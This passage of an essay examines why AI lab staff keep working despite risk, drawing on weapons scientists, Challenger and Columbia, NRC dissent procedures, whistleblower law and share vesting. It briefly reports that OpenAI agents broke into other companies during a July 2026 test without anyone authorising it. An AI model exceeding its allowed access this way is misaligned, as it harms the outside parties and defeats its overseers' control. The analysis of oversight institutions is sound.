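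So far, candor has had its quickest effect on politicians. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Such reactions could eventually lead to laws that restrain the companies. There is hardly any public evidence that staff who speak frankly then change their work, apart from the few who quit.

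### MacKenzie's certainty trough

Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried resembles a finding about nuclear missiles. In his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers, officers and officials came to believe that a missile would land close to its target. The United States had never fired one along its wartime route over the Arctic, so engineers had to infer its accuracy from calculations and from test flights on other routes.

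In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that doubt about a technology is lowest among committed users, who rely on the figures but did not produce them. Doubt is higher among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have seen what can go wrong in a test and how much judgment goes into the result. It is also higher among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies. On a graph of doubt against distance from the laboratory, committed users are in a dip between these two groups. This dip is the *certainty trough*. The curve is a sketch of a pattern that several studies suggested, and nobody plotted it from measurements.

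People at the far end used uncertainty about missile accuracy to argue for bombers, for larger warheads and for canceling the MX missile, according to MacKenzie, quoted in *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006).

Some makers sounded confident. Charles Stark Draper of MIT championed inertial guidance, which steers a missile with gyroscopes and needs no outside signal. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow said it was fundamentally impossible. *Inventing Accuracy* (Koch and Chanoch, 2011), a student essay on MacKenzie's book, recounts how Draper organized a classified conference on inertial guidance. Gamow did not turn up, and the military took his absence as an admission that he was wrong. Draper was right that accurate guidance was possible, but he had promised it before he could be sure of delivering it.

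*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) has a good explanation for people like Draper. Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. Scientists close to the research tended to be cautious about its future, but made confident promises when they needed investment. Brown and Michael suggest that the same person moves between the roles of doubting researcher and entrepreneur raising money from the research, without necessarily feeling any contradiction.

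The trough fits AI staff only if one separates doubt about whether AI will become extremely powerful from doubt about whether anyone can control it. Pachocki has little of the first and much of the second. An AI executive can therefore express certainty to investors and worry to senators without changing roles in quite the way Brown and Michael describe. A warning that AI is dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which is what investors want to hear.

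The trough predicts that the people most confident that AI can be controlled will be those who depend on it but didn't make it, such as salespeople, investors and officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may be an example. According to Axios, he said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. He evidently worried more about losing the race than about what the winner would build. But he may have weighed the same risks differently, and one official can't establish a pattern.

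Marks was also talking about seniority, not closeness to the research. A junior researcher who reads a model's reasoning all day may be closer to the research than a vice president who hasn't run an experiment in years. Closeness also can't explain Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and OpenAI's did not, because both groups make frontier models. The difference, if real, must come from whom the companies hire or what people learn there.

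Anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a more basic objection in a 2005 study of climate modelers. Lahsen interviewed and observed modelers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. Lahsen also found it difficult to separate producers from users, as it is at AI companies, where researchers use earlier models to build later ones. If Lahsen's finding carries over, the people who train a model could be too attached to it to notice faults that customers or outside testers would find. Senior AI staff's worries deserve attention, but working closely with the technology does not make their estimates correct.

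### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

AI companies sell products that customers use constantly, so their staff can say the work already does people some good, a reason bomb designers never had. But AI staff can't take comfort, as the designers did, in the idea that somebody else will decide whether the harm happens, if the harm could begin inside their own laboratory. A president has to decide to launch a missile, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test without anyone deciding that they should.

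Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* finds one strong similarity, that the people who create a technology often have little say in how others use it. This describes an ordinary AI engineer fairly well but a chief executive badly. Groves had authority over the scientists who wrote the Franck Report and could ignore it, but nobody has comparable authority over Altman or Amodei.

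Most of the differences Martin and Halina list between the Manhattan Project and AI concern how well defined the work was. By 1942 physicists understood fission, the problem was clear, and after the Trinity test everyone knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina also wrote, around 2019, that no AI project had anything like the Manhattan Project's budget, about $30 billion in today's money, but AI spending has since made that comparison outdated. AI's lack of a clear endpoint still matters. Germany's surrender and the Trinity test were obvious occasions to ask whether to continue, though few people did. AI staff get a slightly better model every few weeks, and no release is the natural time for a meeting like Wilson's.

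Manhattan Project scientists also faced a wartime enemy. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* points out that many of them thought they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are pursuing a success that may hurt them. For a physicist in 1943, finishing second meant that Hitler would get the bomb first. An AI researcher who shares Hubinger's fears also has to worry about finishing first, which makes the replacement argument considerably weaker.

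One signer of the July letter, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists went ahead with their test despite thinking it might ignite the atmosphere, and he worried that competition with China over AI would lead to similar gambles. AI companies have less justification for such a gamble than the Manhattan Project had, because Bethe and his colleagues had calculated that the fire could not spread, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

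AI staff can also check their claims about rivals more easily than weapons scientists could. Alibek did not see Fort Detrick until 1991, while Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. American staff know less about Chinese companies, and they disagree about them. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated a desire to cooperate on safety, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while competitors advanced.

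A worried AI researcher can easily move to a company that seems more careful, whereas a Livermore designer who disliked the management had few other places to design warheads. If enough worried researchers move, they will become concentrated at the companies that seem more careful. That might explain both the contrast Coxon drew between his employers and Anthropic's large share of the letter's signatures, even if neither company changed anyone's mind.

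Owning shares in their company makes AI staff's motives harder to judge. No Livermore designer got richer when a warhead went into production. AI staff may profit for as long as their company keeps growing, so staying is weaker evidence of their principles than it was for the designers, and leaving early is stronger evidence. Coxon quit two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Shares can eventually make leaving easier, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth no longer needs the salary.

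Finally, AI staff work amid the kind of public debate that secrecy largely prevented for weapons scientists. Hubinger could publish his estimate without facing the prison sentence a weapons designer would have received for publishing a warhead's weaknesses. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones because the public had already turned against data centers. He also describes how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. Staff hear the public debate too, so a change in what they say may reflect the public mood as much as anything they saw at work.

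### What would settle the open predictions

Testing the prediction about reasons requires evidence from before and after a stated reason stops applying. A researcher could ask AI staff now, in confidence, what they would do if China joined a slowdown that outsiders could verify. If China did join, those who had cited the race as their reason for continuing should want to slow down. If they instead cited medical progress as a reason to continue, their response would fit the prediction from the weapons studies.

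Personnel records could show why people leave. If fear drives departures, they should rise after alarming events such as the July break-ins, including among people who never post about it. If money matters more, departures should cluster just after shares vest or staff become able to sell them. The records would have to include where people went next, because someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has not left the industry.

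Someone could look for Gusterson's effect by asking the engineers who train a model to estimate the chance of losing control of it, before and after it passes a safety test. The test's designers could separately say how much a pass should lower that estimate. If the engineers' estimates fell much further, they would be mistaking a passed test for control of the model. Asking salespeople, safety researchers and investors the same question would check for the certainty trough, provided they were also asked how powerful they expected AI to become. The survey would need a random sample, since volunteers are probably more worried than their colleagues, or at least more willing to talk.

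A study of outside criticism would have to question the same employees before and after a large protest, and keep following anyone who resigned.

Candor is perhaps the easiest to study, because 867 people signed the July letter by name on its first day. A researcher could match each signer with a colleague in a similar job who did not sign, then track over the next few years who refused a project, moved to safety work, supported a binding law or left the industry. If signers did these things no more often than their colleagues, signing did not restrain them. The letter might not be the cause even if signers did them more often, because people who sign such letters were probably already more worried. It would help to know what each person was already planning before July 28.

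## Institutional designs that counteract these mechanisms

Institutions can try to weaken the mechanisms before those studies are done. NASA, the American space agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, have been trying designs for this the longest. AI companies have tried some of the same designs, but only for a few years.

| What keeps the work going | Design meant to counter it | Where people have tried it |
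|---|---|---|
| Reasons that outlast their premises | Leaving conditions | AI company policies |
| Gradual acceptance of risk | Engineers outside a program who control its safety limits | NASA |
| Silence | Formal dissent procedures | The NRC and other US agencies |
| Dependence on the employer | Whistleblower law, and pay that doesn't depend on staying | California and the European Union |
| Professional identity | Oaths and codes | Medicine, engineering, computing |
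| The replacement argument | Limits that bind rivals too | Reactor licensing, the 1963 test ban |

### Leaving conditions

Feynman said it had not occurred to him to reconsider his work when Germany was defeated. A note from 1943 recording that he was there because of Germany might have reminded him to. For an individual, a leaving condition serves mainly as this kind of reminder. The person writes down their reason for joining before the work becomes absorbing and before they have a career in the laboratory to defend.

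Rotblat had something like this in his head, because he had worked out his reason before there was a project to recruit him. He still took most of a year to act on it.

Some experimental evidence supports writing conditions in advance. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways of getting people to stop putting money into a failing product. One method that worked was to set a minimum target beforehand, below which the policy would change. But the budgets were imaginary, and no participant's friends or salary depended on the product.

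A good condition names something that other people could observe, such as "I will leave if the company trains its next model before outside evaluators have finished testing the last one." "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is almost useless, because the researcher can always find some sign of seriousness. It helps to separate events that would mean leaving from warning signs that would only oblige the researcher to reconsider staying, and to give a copy of the conditions to a friend outside the company who will ask about them.

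Organizations can usually rewrite the conditions they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some changes are legitimate, since a company may learn that its tests don't work as planned. A company could allow for such changes by giving six months' notice before it loosens a condition, or by requiring an outsider's consent. The American rules on dangerous biology are stronger because the scientists they bind can't rewrite them.

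Conditions for leaving also work only for events that people foresaw when they set them. They offer little protection against a danger that grows in steps too small to trigger a condition.

### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint where the cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned NASA about the cold.

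The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. According to Psych Safety's piece of the same title, she spent ten years on the case and rejected the conclusion of a presidential commission and the press that NASA's managers, under pressure of time and money, had knowingly overridden the engineers.

Vaughan's explanation starts years before the Challenger disaster. The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, it did. Engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and they did the same when damage appeared again. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, as Hond explains in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). Each new case of damage looked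 ordinary beside earlier cases that had done no harm. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal, though nobody decides to lower the standard.

She also blamed the way NASA divided up knowledge. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes groups that kept information to themselves and a culture of explaining away unwelcome test results.

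The night before the launch, the engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Their evidence was thin, partly because gas had also got past an O-ring on a warm day. NASA's managers challenged it, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. In effect, the engineers had to prove the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe.

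The reasons for flying still held, unlike the reasons for building the bomb at Los Alamos, but people had come to accept more damage. An AI company could drift in the same way if it compared each model's misbehavior with the previous model's instead of with a standard set before training either.

Vaughan's account may be a little too kind to the managers, since the engineers did see the danger the night before the Challenger launch and said so. But engineers have to accept some surprises in order to fly at all, and most turn out to be harmless. One way to tell whether they are learning from these surprises or just getting used to them is to ask whether anybody had said beforehand which result would ground the fleet.

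### Engineers outside the program

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and NASA had got used to it. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues studied the accident and found that technical experts had trouble expressing dissent or sharing bad news.

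The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority. According to the board's summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority should have complete control over technical requirements and any waivers to them. A waiver lets a spacecraft fly although some part of it doesn't meet a requirement, and a manager with a launch date to meet is the wrong person to grant one. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick).

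NASA set up the authority and later gave its engineers funding separate from the programs they oversaw. According to SpaceRef, a panel reviewing the shuttle's return to flight judged in 2005 that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. But *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures* (Kestenbaum, 2005) quotes some of the panel's members complaining that NASA still suffered from "smugness substituting for knowledge."

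The new arrangement did change how NASA handled a dispute in June 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* came home safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right. But unlike in 1986, the objection reached the top of the agency, and the administrator overruled it openly.

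Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing, is a less encouraging case. In June 2024 it lost some of its ability to maneuver while carrying two astronauts to the space station. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had allowed engineering decisions to be influenced by its goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts. The Space Review quotes him as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds."

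SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reports that overlapping roles made it unclear who had the authority to decide, and that people saw the program's leaders as dismissive of dissent. One official quoted by Roulette said the teams had no clear way to resolve their conflicts.

This is close to what the *Columbia* board had tried to prevent. NASA did eventually make the cautious choice and bring Starliner home without its crew, and its technical authority may have stopped other bad decisions that never became news. Without a count of those, we can't easily judge how well the design works. It evidently isn't enough by itself when leaders badly want a program to succeed.

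AI companies have taken small steps in this direction. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever used that power. Delaying a release also comes too late to prevent dangers that arise during a model's training or testing, as the July 2026 break-ins did.

### Formal dissent at the NRC

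An independent authority can't act on a problem that nobody reports. In 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a "differing professional opinion" procedure for staff who disagree with an established agency position. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains how it works.

The employee submits an objection, either under their own name or anonymously through a surrogate. At least three people normally review it. Where possible, they come from outside the chains of command involved, and one is supposed to come from a list the employee provides. They report to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top career official. In 2006 the NRC added a "non-concurrence" process for objecting to a decision before it is final.

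NRC (2014), POGO, an internal study of reprisals released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) provide figures on use:

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Differing professional opinions filed | 2004 to 2014 | 28, leading to 24 decisions |
| Average use per year | 2010 to 2018 | About 3 differing opinions and 15 non-concurrences |
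| Usual time to resolve a differing opinion | 2005 to 2013 | 200 to 300 days, against a recommended 120 |
| Staff willing to use either procedure | 2015 | About 62 percent |
| Staff unwilling to use either | 2015 | About 15 percent, most of whom feared the consequences |
| Use of both procedures together | 2026 | About 10 times a year or fewer |

An NRC employee whose dissent about reactor fuel was first rejected appealed and, in 2019, won changes to the agency's policies. In the 2014 survey, all nine respondents said that managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC sent the survey only to the 12 filers who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left over how managers treated them. Studies of weapons scientists who stayed likewise miss those who left.

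Other surveys gave much worse results. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters of the respondents who had used the non-concurrence process reported poor performance reviews afterwards. Only 32 percent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. POGO reports that in 2016 every respondent who had filed a differing opinion described a negative consequence.

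These were small groups, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The NRC's inspector general had also checked some of the claims for a 2010 audit. Several people had received lower ratings just after filing a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not show that the objection was the cause. The suspicion alone may deter people from speaking up. Troy Pruett, a senior regional manager at the NRC, complained in 2017 that executives described differing opinions as "nuclear bombs."

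Harrison (2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* and collected more than 400 concerns about them. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided the cases worried about how much effort it took. The people he interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserved a formal way to express their views and get an answer.

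Letting employees file objections is a decent principle, but a procedure that produces only a polite reply may ease their consciences without restraining anyone. An employee who gets such a reply may feel that they have done their duty and return to the work they objected to.

Delay can make an objection pointless too. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona where one of two emergency generators exploded during a test. The owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only the other generator, and NRC staff filed differing opinions against the agency's approval. If their case had taken the usual 200 days or more, the 62 days would have ended long before a ruling.

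In March 2026 the NRC set a new target of 11 to 21 business days for answering differing opinions. It will rank each objection by its importance to safety and spend more effort on the serious ones. Mike King, the agency's top career official, told Nuclear News that many objections were not very significant and that reviews would be just as thorough. Faster answers would help in a case like Palo Verde. But dissenters and managers often disagree about how serious a problem is, so by ranking an objection the agency could settle the dispute before anyone has reviewed the objection.

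A written objection can still be useful after managers reject it, because outsiders can ask to see it. In September, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency for the non-concurrences its staff had filed.

Other agencies' dissent procedures offer staff more or less than the NRC's does. Employees who use the State Department's Dissent Channel usually get a reply within 60 days, but nobody has to resolve the disagreement. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees used it to oppose President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go." The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, adopted a procedure in 2005 and opened it to contractors' staff. A manager who wants to depart from the reviewers' recommendation needs a senior official's approval, so ignoring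 the reviewers takes more effort than agreeing with them. But the procedure covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health, so it would not have covered Woodruff's objections to what Teller told the government about the X-ray laser.

### Speaking without losing everything

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but a threat like this can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual.

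On June 4, 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted staff to be free to go public. They noted that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

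Lawmakers have since filled part of this gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 |
| Whom it protects | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
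| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law, or serious dangers even if legal |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But it probably wouldn't protect a researcher who works on pretraining, as Coxon did. Other California law protects anyone who reports lawbreaking, so it doesn't help someone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

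The EU's protection covers more people and in some circumstances lets them go to the press, but it is doubtful that it would help someone employed in San Francisco much. The federal bill would be the most useful to American staff because it covers dangers that don't involve breaking the law and stops employers from using contracts to make staff give up the protection. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

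These rules are too new to know how well they work. The NRC's policies forbid retaliation, but many of its staff fear it anyway, which is a reason to expect only modest results. The rules also don't help people who simply want to leave.

### Paying people so that they can leave

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares that employees earn, or *vest*, over several years. For example, a researcher due $4 million in shares over the next four years gets $1 million on top of her salary for each year she stays, whatever she thinks of the work. While the company remains private, it can also control when she sells her shares. Under OpenAI's old terms, it could exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged.

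Paying in cash would remove this tie, though a young company may not have the cash. Altman's early plan to pay researchers in other startups' shares would have removed it too. Vesting shares in small, frequent amounts would also help, because nobody would be two months away from a fortune, as Coxon was. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff work six months before any shares vest. The change was meant to attract recruits, but it also meant they would lose less money by leaving early.

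A company could go further and let shares keep vesting for a year after an employee resigns over safety and explains why to the board. Some people would invent a safety concern to collect the money. The company could avoid judging their sincerity by paying everyone who leaves, but this would be expensive and might encourage people it wants to keep to leave. Even then, it isn't clear that many more people would resign, since the Los Alamos physicists had no shares to lose and nearly all stayed.

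### Oaths and codes

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Rotblat suggested that scientists take something like the Hippocratic oath. In a 1999 editorial in *Science*, he recommended a pledge written by an American student group. Its signers promise to consider the ethics of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment." He expected the effect to be largely symbolic, but hoped an oath would make young scientists think about the consequences of a field before they entered it.

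Paul Brown could have sincerely signed that pledge at Livermore, because he intended his warheads to prevent a war. Hubinger could sign it too. The pledge prohibits malice, which was never the main problem in any of these laboratories.

Experiments suggest that an oath's wording matters a great deal. In 2025 Zickfeld and colleagues published a test of 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a game in which they could cheat on their taxes for money. Ten of the oaths raised the share of tax people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no clear effect. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from their work. Some had first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, but it made no detectable difference to their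 decisions.

The players in the tax game took their oath just before facing a simple temptation to lie, and they all knew what the honest answer was. The developers had to work out what was right, and a general code didn't help them much. An AI researcher's position is more like the developers', and any oath the researcher had taken would probably be years old by the time it mattered.

An oath might do more if it prohibited a particular act, such as presenting a failed safety test as a pass. Woodruff resigned over a standard of that kind. It would also help if breaking the oath had consequences, but AI researchers, unlike doctors, have no license to lose.

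### A researcher whose reason fails

Suppose Priya, a researcher, trains models at an AI company. For two years she has told her friends that she stays because a careless rival, Vector, would otherwise build superintelligence first. Inspectors then confirm that Vector has shut down its largest training runs and accepted permanent monitoring. No other company is close to building superintelligence, but Priya's company continues its work.

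In a laboratory with none of these designs, little happens. Monday's meeting is about a training run that keeps crashing. A week later a colleague remarks that the medical benefits alone would justify the work, and Priya finds this convincing. It may be true, but she had never mentioned medicine before. She raises Vector with her manager, who agrees it's an interesting question but writes nothing down. She decides to think about it properly after November, when her shares worth $1 million vest, but by then there are rumors of a new rival.

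Suppose the laboratory adopts all of these designs. When Priya joined, she wrote that she would stop making models more capable if the leading rival verifiably stopped, and she gave a copy to a friend. In March the friend calls her about it. Priya still likes the medical argument, but now she has to explain why she didn't include it in what she wrote.

She files a formal objection to the next training run, arguing that the race that set its schedule is over. Three reviewers, one of them from her list, have 21 days to answer in writing. They find that the company waived an alignment test in January to keep up with Vector. The safety authority, which doesn't report to the head of training, withdraws the waiver because the reason for it no longer applies, so the run has to wait for the test.

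On the larger question, the reviewers agree with the company that the medical benefits are worth pursuing. Priya can accept that and stay, but write a new condition that she will leave if the company moves the model from drug research to automating AI research. Or she can leave now, and her shares will keep vesting for a year. Staying wouldn't show that her first reason was a rationalization, because when it failed she stopped, reconsidered, and got a dangerous shortcut reversed.

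This laboratory could still fail her. She might have written something too vague to trigger. Her manager might give her duller work afterwards, as some NRC dissenters believe happened to them. The chief executive might overrule the safety authority, though he would have to do it openly, as Griffin did.

### Limits that bind rivals

The biggest weakness in Priya's story is that it depends on Vector stopping, which nothing in her own laboratory caused. If Vector had kept racing, her condition would not have been met. The reviewers would probably have found the schedule reasonable, and the safety authority would have been under pressure to leave the waiver in place.

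These designs can make a company more careful, but they also tend to make it slower. In the terms used earlier for the replacement argument, they lower U, the risk if the careful company leads, but may also lower q, its chance of leading. If a reckless rival is close behind, the total risk could go up. Resignations and oaths have a similar problem, because when people who keep their promises leave, the company may replace them with people who never made any. A company that believes the replacement argument can therefore sound responsible while rejecting all of these designs.

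The NRC's dissenters work for a regulator, which gives them an advantage that no AI company can give its staff. If one of them persuades the agency that a type of fuel is unsafe, the new rule applies to every reactor in the country, and no owner gains by being less careful. A dissenter at Anthropic or OpenAI can slow down only their own company.

A national licensing law could do the same for American AI companies, but covering foreign rivals would require an agreement between governments and a way to check compliance. The 1963 test ban was fairly easy to check because explosions in the atmosphere can be detected from far away. The Biological Weapons Convention was harder to check, as Biopreparat showed. AI probably falls in between. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data center's power use, but they would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm or a dangerous experiment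 small enough to look like ordinary computing.

That leaves a job for insiders even under a treaty. Pasechnik had to defect before he could tell the British about Biopreparat.
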